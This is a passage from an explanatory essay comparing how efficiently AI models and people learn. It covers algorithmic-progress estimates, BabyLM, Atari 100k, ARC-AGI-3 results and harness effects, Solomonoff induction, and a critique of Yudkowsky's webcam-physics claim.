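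Measured progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need about half the computation of ordinary Transformers at any scale. If a developer adopts this design and then only makes its models larger, their efficiency will appear to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but won't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

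Newer estimates still have this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives yearly gains of 5- to 8-fold for Meta's Llama models, but assumes that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, because there was too little data to check. This untested assumption matters for forecasts of takeoff. It also weakens any inference about learning, because an algorithm that gains most from enormous training runs isn't necessarily better at learning from a few examples.

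### Why open models catch up quickly

Patel also cites as evidence that data drives progress how closely open models, whose parameters anyone can download, follow closed ones. A competitor can collect training data by asking a closed model questions, he argues, but can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way. If architecture and training tricks were responsible for most progress, open models should take longer to catch up.

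Open models' lag behind closed models is fairly well established, at least on general tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at four months since January 2026, and Epoch AI's *open weights vs closed weights models* gave an earlier average of three months. The lag varies by skill, and open models were about seven months behind on questions about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

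But an ability can be easy to copy regardless of what made it possible. If a company discovered an algorithm that learned like a person, its competitors could still train their own models on the resulting model's answers. Those models would acquire some of its skills but not its way of learning. The short lag is therefore better evidence of how followers catch up than of how leaders improve.

Methods also spread faster than Patel's argument assumes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with much less training computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

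A steady gap in computing power could produce a steady lag as well. Suppose the leaders have ten times as much computation as the followers, and everyone's training computation grows 4.1-fold a year while software improves 3-fold. Effective computation then grows about 12-fold a year, and the followers are

log 10 / log 12.3 ≈ 0.92 years,

or 11 months, behind. The newsletter guesses that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap several times over. If it makes up for a factor of four, the remaining gap of 2.5 gives a lag of just over four months. In this example, copied data is very important to the followers, as Patel believes, but computing power could still be responsible for most of the leaders' progress.

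*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.5. It also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computation they need for a given ability. These differences could come from private data as well as private methods, but either way they suggest that competitors don't copy everything quickly.

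In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert writes that leading American companies pay very high prices for new datasets and practice environments, and that their followers catch up partly by buying them later at a steep discount. This supports Patel's emphasis on data and doesn't depend on distillation. Lambert also warns that researchers have little evidence about newer kinds of work, where he expects open models to struggle, so the measured lag may understate the real one.

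### Extending the trends

The table shows how much forecasts of sample efficiency would differ if someone extended these trends. It assumes that developers split each saving equally between using fewer parameters and less text, and that the gap starts at 100,000-fold.

| Basis of the trend | Yearly saving in computation | Yearly saving in text | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes alone, Patel and Han | 1.24-fold | 1.11-fold | 107 |
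| Recipes and data, Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 1.25-fold | 51 |
| Central estimate, Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 21 |
| Ho's best guess, including later training | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 10 |

Only the top row is meant to isolate improvements in the learner. The faster trends also reflect better data, growing returns from larger training runs, or both. These trends make it reasonable to expect the cost of a given ability to keep falling as long as companies keep buying chips and improving their data, but they are not a good reason to expect models that learn a new job from as few examples as a person does.

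They also don't show that such models are a century away. Few developers tried to use less text while it was abundant, so the past rate may be a poor guide to what they could achieve now. Reinforcement learning improved much faster when researchers measured how much practice a system needed, and entrants in the Slowrun contest made large gains within months. A new learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would also break the trend.

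Progress that comes from data could speed up. Ryan Greenblatt points out that many past improvements in training corpora look like the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and keeping whichever works best. In nanochat, replacing one public corpus with another, ClimbMix, cut the training time needed to reach a target score by about 27 per cent, although nanochat used only the first 2 per cent of ClimbMix. *AutoData* (2026) applies the trial-and-error approach to nanochat, using AI agents to look for a better 2 per cent.

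Such a search could make pretraining much cheaper without making the model a better learner. Most of the corpora Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Better selection can't supply examples the archive doesn't contain. Automated researchers would have to generate the missing examples, pay people for them, or find a way for models to learn from fewer.

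## How people and machines compare when given the same experience

Researchers have also studied the gap by giving a machine about as much experience with a language or game as a person had, and then testing both. None of these comparisons is perfectly even, because people bring a lifetime of other experience and the newest models have already been trained on much of the internet.

### A hundred million words

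Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train the best language model they can on about as much language as a child encounters. For 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 100 million words for the main track and 10 million for a smaller one. The higher limit matches Knoche's estimate for a twelve-year-old. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may train on the text up to ten times and use as much computing power as they like. A model in the main track can therefore process a billion words, counting repeats.

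The tests mainly cover grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the contest as a competition to do well on specific syntax tests. BLiMP, for instance, consists of sentence pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Other tests cover simple knowledge of the world.

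*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores for models trained on 100 million words under the 2026 rules. The table compares the organisers' GPT-2 baseline with the model with the best average score, which learned to split words into tokens as it trained.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 baseline | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| Supplement to BLiMP | 50% | 65.0% | 68.7% |
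| Properties of things (COMPS) | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 37.5% | 36.6% | 40.0% |
| Keeping track of objects | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

On BLiMP, the better model got 56 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. It got 11 per cent of the way on basic world knowledge and only 3 per cent on keeping track of objects, though *Squeezing More from Limited Data* describes these two tests as among the noisier ones. After a childhood's worth of text, the model had learned a good deal of grammar but very little about what the sentences describe. A twelve-year-old can remember which toy is in which box, although the table has no scores for children.

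This would be expected if children learn about objects mostly by seeing and handling them, and then learn words for what they already know. It would also be expected if the models have a worse learning algorithm. A text-only contest can't distinguish the two explanations, because the model lacks both the child's senses and the child's brain. The challenge has also had tracks in which models learn from pictures or by interacting with a larger model.

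None of the tests in the table requires a model to master a new skill or hold a conversation. BabyLM therefore measures what a model has learned from its training text, and provides little evidence about marginal sample efficiency.

Some linguists argue that a system trained on strings of words can't learn the nested structure of language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that models do learn such structure, but accept that models trained on about as much data as a human gets may behave differently.

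One example holds the training data fixed. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front, even though "is" comes first in the sentence. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on this kind of task learned a rule based on word order. Later researchers used the same dataset with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure. At least in this small case, the first networks failed because of how they learned, not because they had too few examples.

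### Two hours of Atari

In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which is about two hours of play. Researchers then compare its score with a person's score and with the score from pressing buttons at random:

normalised score = (program − random) / (person − random).

A result of 1 means the program played as well as the person. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, which it calls superhuman performance.

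The average hides a large spread. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. It got about 14 times the human result in Breakout and 12 times in Demon Attack, and these two games alone contribute more than a third of the total. (Recalculating from the published scores for each game gives a mean of 2.7 and a median of 1.23, slightly different from the reported figures.)

Its other scores, as percentages of the human score, were 62 in Kangaroo, 35 in Battle Zone, 29 in both Hero and Ms Pac-Man, 25 in Frostbite, 19 in Alien, 10 in Amidar, 6 in Chopper Command, 5 in Seaquest, 0.1 in Private Eye and zero in Freeway.

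In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A person can guess the aim by looking at the screen. A program that starts with random parameters has to reach the other side by accident before it gets any points to learn from. The first EfficientZero reached about three quarters of the human score in this game, so the newer version's score of zero doesn't show that the method can't learn it. But in nine of the 26 games, none of the nine programs that Wang and colleagues list reached the human score.

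### Planning inside a learned model

EfficientZero V2 learns so much from two hours of play by practising on its own predictions of the game. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, called the state. A second takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the points scored. A third generates candidate actions, and a fourth estimates how many points will eventually follow from a given state.

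Before each move, the program selects several promising actions and simulates what would happen after each. It then drops the worse half of them and spends more simulations on the rest, until one action remains. It values a simulated sequence of H steps as

V = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H v(s_H).

Each r is a predicted reward, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less, and v(s_H) is the fourth network's estimate for the state where the simulation stops. This last term accounts for the rest of the game, so the program can look only a few steps ahead.

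Training then adjusts the third network to suggest the action that the search chose, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The program also reruns the search on recordings of its earlier play with its improved model, so it can learn from one real experience several times. Early in training, the model is still poor and its errors would spoil these estimates, so Wang and colleagues rely on the points actually scored. They also do this for recent play.

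In simulated control tasks, EfficientZero V2 uses 32 imagined states to plan each decision. At that rate, 100,000 decisions would involve 3.2 million imagined steps, equivalent to 64 hours of play. Repeated searches of old recordings would add more imagined steps.

Byrnes objected to leaving out AlphaZero's imagined games, so he would presumably count those 64 hours. He argues that imagining a game takes attention away from the real one. If so, a person can't fit 64 hours of imagined play into a two-hour session, and the program's real experience matches the person's only because it practises so much more in its predictions.

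Whether to count the imagined steps depends on the question. For someone training a robot that breaks when it falls, only the real attempts are expensive, and EfficientZero V2 needs few of them. The imagined steps matter when asking whether the program learns the way people do. They also matter to Byrnes's forecast that a gaming chip could train a human-level AI, because imagined practice uses computing power.

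Dreamer 4, a system that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in 2025, takes imagined practice further. It first learned to predict Minecraft from 2,500 hours of video of paid players, recorded with their mouse and keyboard actions. It then practised entirely inside its predictions, using events marked in the recordings as rewards. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of decisions in the right order, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it without playing the real game during training. It did much better than an earlier approach that used about 100 times as much data.

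When Dreamer 4 was given all 2,500 hours of video but the corresponding actions for only 100 hours, it still learned most of what it otherwise would have about the effects of actions. This is encouraging for robotics, where ordinary video is plentiful but recordings of controls are scarce. However, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and a new player needs far less time to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 was also at a disadvantage, because it couldn't try anything for itself as a person can.

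### Taking away what people know

The Atari programs start with almost no knowledge, while the people they compete against already know about roads, ladders and enemies. To find out how much this knowledge helps, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a player climbs platforms, collects a key and opens a door. They then disguised its parts without changing its layout, rules or solution. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

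| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background that hides where one can walk or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| The same hidden background, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes |
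| Plain objects hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual information about objects disguised | 20 minutes |

Turning the game on its side raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The general assumptions mattered most. Players coped fairly well when they couldn't recognise a key, but did much worse when they couldn't tell which things were objects. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so in the version with plain blocks.

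In the hardest version, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay because so many players gave up. They report times for those who finished, so the true effect is probably larger than the elevenfold increase in completion time, from 1.8 to 20 minutes.

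The disguises also made the screen more cluttered, which might slow any learner. To test this, the researchers trained a curiosity-driven reinforcement learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. Its performance did not change significantly when they disguised what objects meant, which things were objects, or where the player could walk. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its network was built to treat similar patterns alike. Most of the human slowdown therefore seems to come from losing useful assumptions.

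But it doesn't account for the whole gap. In an earlier version of the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. If disguising everything made people need eleven times as many actions there too, the ratio would still be about 120. This is a rough estimate, because the elevenfold figure measures time in a different game. People playing the disguised game also still knew a great deal, including that things fall, that the left arrow usually moves a character left, and that a game has a goal. And the program dates from 2017, so the remaining gap could now be smaller.

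Useful assumptions can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues made another game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a program human assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the opposite experiment. They built a program called EMPA that began with the assumption that a game contains objects, that objects of the same kind follow the same rules, and that things happen when they touch. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games, using this measure of efficiency:

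(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / actions taken).

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the 90 games, and did better than people in about two thirds of them. DDQN, a well-known deep learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In a game called Zelda, people and EMPA finished within 500 actions, while DDQN took 100,000 to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

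EMPA learns by writing a description of the game's rules and revising it. It prefers descriptions θ that explain what it has seen:

p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) × p(θ).

With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. If all were equally likely beforehand, identifying the right one would take about 125 bits of evidence. That isn't much, because seeing what happens when two kinds of object touch can rule out a huge number of descriptions at once.

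To get that evidence, EMPA looks for kinds of objects it has never seen touch and plans a way to bring them together. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this with random exploration, the program failed badly in many games, even though it kept all its prior knowledge. Removing parts of its planning method also left it unable to win a single level of some games. So human-level speed here required both prior knowledge and using that knowledge to choose what to try next.

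The researchers gave EMPA two large advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions, while people had to interpret a picture. Its rule descriptions were also written in a version of the language the game designers had used, so the correct description was always available to it, which isn't guaranteed in the real world. The result supports Knoche's emphasis on prior knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a network could learn such assumptions from less data than models now use.

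Language models don't learn efficiently from scratch, but pretraining might give them assumptions as useful as the ones Tsividis and colleagues wrote by hand. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026, is one way to test this.

### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that its designers tried to make unlike any existing game. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

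The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person takes h actions to complete a level and the machine takes a, the machine's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent. One that took ten times as many would score 1 per cent, but the organisers stop a model once it has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) emphasises that internal computation doesn't count against the score. A model can think for an hour before pressing a key without losing points.

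*VISTA* (2026) reports that the human study involved 486 members of the public, with ten first-time players for each game and a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers accepted a game only if at least two of its ten players finished every level. Their statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that everybody did. The human figure for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if the number of players is even.

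Leaving out players who failed makes this a demanding standard. But the organisers paid people for their time and for each completed game, so players had little reason to save actions. Someone who presses a key to see what happens may learn just as efficiently as someone who thinks for a minute first, but would get a worse score.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second set-up, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

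### Help from the harness

The two results differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
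| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, so the fair comparison still shows a large improvement in the model itself.

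The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it treats them alike, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people. A person remembers what she was thinking a moment ago and doesn't have to rebuild her understanding from a page of notes after every move, and this kind of memory contains no hints about the game.

The Standard scores also suggest that memory was the main difficulty. Astra did better there with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because a model that can't reason in private writes more of its working into the notes. It used the notes to record object positions, the rules it had found and the steps it planned, in a compact notation of its own.

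Other harnesses preserve memory but also include strategies that people devised. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent, but in another game the score was zero with or without it. The strategies worked for some games but not for others, so a score achieved with such a harness partly measures what its designers knew.

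### Earlier training on similar puzzles

Astra might also have been trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles made of coloured squares. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The Foundation thinks developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions until little in the real test is new.

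For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize kept 110 of the 135 games private and gave them rules that overlap little with those of the public games. This makes memorised solutions useless, but practice on thousands of other invented games could still teach a model what such games tend to be like. The scores can't show how much such practice Astra had. If it had a lot, its few actions would be more like an experienced player's first attempt at a new game than a beginner's.

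The 486 human players had relevant practice too. Many must have played video games before, and all had spent years dealing with objects and obstacles. The result shows that a trained model can now learn these games from as little direct experience as a person, but not whether the model or the person needed more experience beforehand.

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a step change in how efficiently AI learns in new environments. That fairly describes how Astra behaves during a game, but it doesn't show that its training used data more efficiently. A model could learn new games much faster because its developer had given it far more training.

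The score also leaves out the cost of learning. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Like EfficientZero V2, Astra needs less real experience partly because it uses more computing power.

### Learning from the prompt

Astra's parameters don't change while it plays, so it learns about a particular game entirely through in-context learning. Other tests help show what this kind of learning depends on.

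Each task in the first ARC benchmark shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, models that answer without reasoning first were still doing poorly in March 2026, while reasoning had helped other models improve rapidly. A few examples may contain enough information to identify the rule, but a model often has to use computing power to search for it.

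The format of the material also affects the comparison. *DiG-bench* (2026), which tests how well players discover the rules of new text games, includes an experiment with five games modelled on public ARC-AGI-3 games but rewritten as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-3 games at launch, completed every level of the text versions, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. Much of the model's earlier trouble may therefore have been with seeing and spatial reasoning, not with learning rules.

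*ARC-AGI-3* disagrees because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve a game from the same grids once a harness supplied a strategy. But a strategy might work partly by showing the model what to look for, so this doesn't rule out a problem with perception. The text experiment also has weaknesses. It covers only five games, the public games are easier than the private ones, and some of the original spatial puzzles couldn't be translated exactly.

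In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) looked at how the learning happens. They asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games, and collected 144 successful attempts by 64 players. They compared these with published records of language models that had succeeded using various harnesses.

People correctly described 4 per cent of the rules before seeing them in action, and the models described 7 to 11 per cent, depending on the model and harness. People drew analogies to familiar games in 26 per cent of their attempts, and the models did so in 22 per cent. For example, one person thought an object was a teleport pipe from Mario, tried it and dropped the idea, and one model compared a game to peg solitaire. Both groups corrected about three quarters of their recorded mistakes about the rules.

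The clearest difference was that people's descriptions were less precise than the models'. Half of the human attempts included a rough account of a rule, such as an enemy that "follows" the player, without details of its timing. Only 14 per cent of the models' attempts did, and models often recorded exact distances and coordinates. People were also more likely to explore without a particular idea in mind.

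These results fit the view that pretraining gives models useful expectations about new games. They are less reliable for judging whether people or models have more of these expectations, because people don't say everything they think and a model's written record may be much fuller. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the labelling, although they checked samples and found few errors. The comparison covers only successful attempts, so it can't show why people or models fail.

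Liu and colleagues propose new games whose rules contradict familiar expectations. Such games could test how much language models rely on prior knowledge, as the disguised platform game did for people. If models slowed down about as much as people, that would suggest they rely on prior knowledge to a similar degree. A much larger slowdown would suggest that models have learned more about what games are usually like than about how to work out a new one.

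Patel suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. By that measure, Astra has caught up with people in games whose rules never change and that the designers meant to take about 20 minutes at most. The expert skills in Patel's argument about marginal sample efficiency take people months to learn. Comparing people and models on those skills would require giving both the same months of work in the same job, then comparing how well each does it at the end.

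## How far beyond human learning a machine could go

GPT-6 Astra finished ARC-AGI-3 levels in about half as many actions as the human baseline, so even simple games can probably be learned faster than people learn them. Whether machines could also learn a trade or a science from less data than people need depends on how much information the learning requires and how much each observation provides.

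### The fewest answers that could be enough

Suppose a learner has to find the one true explanation among 2³⁰ (about a billion) that it considers equally likely. On average, a yes/no answer rules out at most half of the remaining explanations, so the learner needs at least 30 answers to find the true one.

Errors raise the minimum. If a random 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, the doubt about each one amounts to H(0.1) = 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of information. The minimum becomes

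30 / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 57 answers,

and a learner who wants to be almost certain needs somewhat more.

These figures assume that every question splits the remaining explanations in half. If each question singles out only 1 per cent of them, an answer provides 0.08 bits on average, and the learner needs about 370 answers even if none are wrong.

At 4 bits a token, the language a person encounters by age eighteen contains about 1.1 billion bits. Many useful rules can be written in far fewer bits, so information theory allows a machine to learn them from much less text than people get. But a machine still has to be given any fact that doesn't follow from a rule. For example, a random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits, and a machine couldn't work out the last five digits from the first five, however intelligent it was.

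### The ideal learner

Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, described how a learner with unlimited computing power could make predictions. His method, called Solomonoff induction, combines the predictions of every computer program that reproduces the observations so far, giving more weight to shorter programs.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the weights by treating all programs of some great length ℓ as equally likely. A program that needs only k bits can have any filler after it, so it accounts for 2^(ℓ−k) of the 2^ℓ programs, which is a share of 2^−k. The total weight behind a series of observations x is therefore

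M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over every program p whose output begins with x,

leaving out copies that differ only in their filler. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight.

This learner needs little data when the truth is simple. Suppose it watches a series of zeros and ones that follows a fixed rule, and always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong digit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−K, because the true program, which is K bits long, is never eliminated. The weight can therefore halve at most K times, so the learner makes at most K mistakes, however long the series continues. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the same limit. For a rule that fits in 125 bytes, that is at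 most 1,000 mistakes.

Much of this efficiency comes from giving simple rules substantial probability at the start. The *Treatise* illustrates this with an example about ravens. Someone who initially considers every proportion of black ravens equally likely, and then sees 1,000 black ones, still gives only a 0.1 per cent chance that all of the world's million ravens are black. By contrast, someone who initially gives "all ravens are black" a 50 per cent chance is 99 per cent sure of it after seeing 100 black ones. Solomonoff's method gives some weight to every rule that a computer could follow, so nobody has to choose the promising ones in advance.

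No computer can carry out the whole calculation, because it involves infinitely many programs, some of which run forever. Even a partial search soon requires too much computation, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs. A training run of 10²⁶ operations could perform only one operation on each program of 86 bits, which is less than 11 bytes. A practical learner therefore has to find good explanations without trying most of the bad ones.

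The result also depends on the programming language used to measure a program's length. Leike notes that changing the language changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant, roughly the number of bits it takes to make one language run programs written in the other. But if that constant is a million bits, the learner may make a million extra mistakes. A child whose brain evolved to expect objects, faces and speech might therefore learn some things from less data than Solomonoff induction would with an unsuitable language.

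A learner that also has to act has no such guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using Solomonoff's weights. With a badly chosen language, AIXI can misbehave drastically and never recover, because it doesn't explore enough to correct its initial bias. For example, an agent that starts out almost certain that anything new will end in disaster never tries anything new, so it never finds out it was wrong.

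### Nearly ideal on average

Developers can train networks to approximate the ideal, Solomonoff induction. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2024) describes training them on the output of many different programs, and suggests that language models' ability to learn from a prompt may be a sign that they already do this roughly. It leaves open how to build efficient training data for this purpose.

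A very good approximation can still be a very bad learner in unusual situations. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove this by considering a series whose beginning is so strange that the ideal learner gives it a one-in-a-billion chance. An approximation could replace its next million yes/no predictions with coin flips, and its average loss would rise by at most

10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ × 1 bit = 0.001 bits,

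because it would almost never encounter that beginning. When it did, it would get about half a million predictions wrong. For the ideal learner, the total error grows in proportion to K, the length of the true rule. For an approximation, the worst case adds a term that grows in proportion to 2^K.

The proof shows that such approximations exist, not that trained networks resemble them. The extra error stays small when averaged over all environments, with simple ones counting for more. But the result is a reason not to judge a learner by its average score, since a company's private procedures may be the kind of rare case that training hardly tests. Li and Teng's calculations also support giving important but rare tasks more weight in training as a remedy.

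### Physics from three frames of video

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that people use only a tiny part of the information they receive. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. The first message lasts about a month and a half and contains 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Humanity in this world includes many people as gifted as Einstein, and it studies the message for ten years before the next one arrives. People work out that the messages are pictures of a world with five dimensions of space, and after three pictures they have a theory of its physics that predicts the later ones well.

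Yudkowsky then claims that in the real world, a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would be seriously considering Einstein's. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky accepts that information theory sets a limit, but thinks it is far beyond anything the people in his story achieve. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to it. The story illustrates how much someone might learn from a small amount of data by thinking about it more, but it can't show that our world is as easy to decipher, because he invented both the message and the physics behind it.

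The computational physicist who writes as titotal analysed the apple claim in 2023 and agreed that the first few frames could reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly, two frames might suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could suggest acceleration. But each later frame adds less, because it mostly repeats what the learner could already predict.

Many theories also fit the same frames. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's theory requires an unseen mass, the Earth, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. titotal adds that both example pictures in the article were generated by computer programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a superintelligence that confidently inferred either theory from them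 would have been wrong about the world they showed.

A webcam is also too imprecise to rule out most of the alternatives. Suppose it takes 30 frames a second and shows one metre across 1,000 pixels. An apple released at the first frame has fallen about 22 pixels by the third. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the learner needs at least a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. Gravity is about one part in three million stronger at the bottom of a one-metre fall than at the top. The learner would have to detect that difference to test Newton's law against a constant pull, but the webcam measures the whole fall only to one part in a thousand.

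Watching two apples wouldn't help, because the attraction between them is too weak to see. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes about seven billion times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple by just over a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects, but he used a 160-kilogram ball and a very sensitive balance, enclosed to keep out the wind.

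Part of the dispute is about what it means to consider a theory. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every theory that a computer could simulate, so it gives some to general relativity before seeing any frames. The amount matters. If the shortest program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than the shortest one for constant acceleration, general relativity starts with about 10³⁰ times less weight. Frames that both programs predict equally well don't change that ratio, no matter how long the learner thinks about them.

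titotal's case against Yudkowsky's literal claim is convincing. General relativity may be simpler than it looks to people, and the light in the picture may reveal more physics than the fall does, but a webcam records only three numbers for the light at each point, so much of the detail that physicists used is missing. The argument doesn't refute the broader claim, since titotal also expects that an AI with the results of all the experiments physicists have done could work out the laws far faster than people did.

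### Where machines have an advantage

A machine could come closer than a person to learning from the minimum amount of data in several ways. Larger models need less data, and a data centre can hold a network much larger than the brain. But under the Chinchilla scaling law, making a compute-optimal language model larger can reduce the data it needs by a factor of at most about 8.5.

Exact memory can also reduce the amount of data needed. A researcher who realises in March that temperature affects her results can't recover the temperatures she failed to notice in January. A machine that had stored the full record could go back and check them. The *Dissolving* post estimates how much data a child's optic nerves carry in twelve years, and fifteen 20-terabyte drives would hold all of it. The machine could keep this record separate from its parameters, so it wouldn't have to memorise every detail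 to learn general rules.

In Yudkowsky's story, the machine's advantage is more computation per observation, which also reduces the data each learner needs. A machine could spend a year thinking about an hour of video. Forethought points out that people understand general relativity much better now than Einstein did in 1917, no doubt partly because many physicists have spent a century thinking about it. But the benefit of more computation shrinks as less remains to be learned from the data. This happened when models made hundreds of extra passes through 100 million tokens.

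Designers, unlike evolution, can also test and improve the learning method directly, as Forethought argues. A developer can start the next model with every parameter the last one learned, whereas each child has to start again from a genome. This reduces the data needed for each new skill, although the first model still had to learn from data.

### Choosing the next experiment

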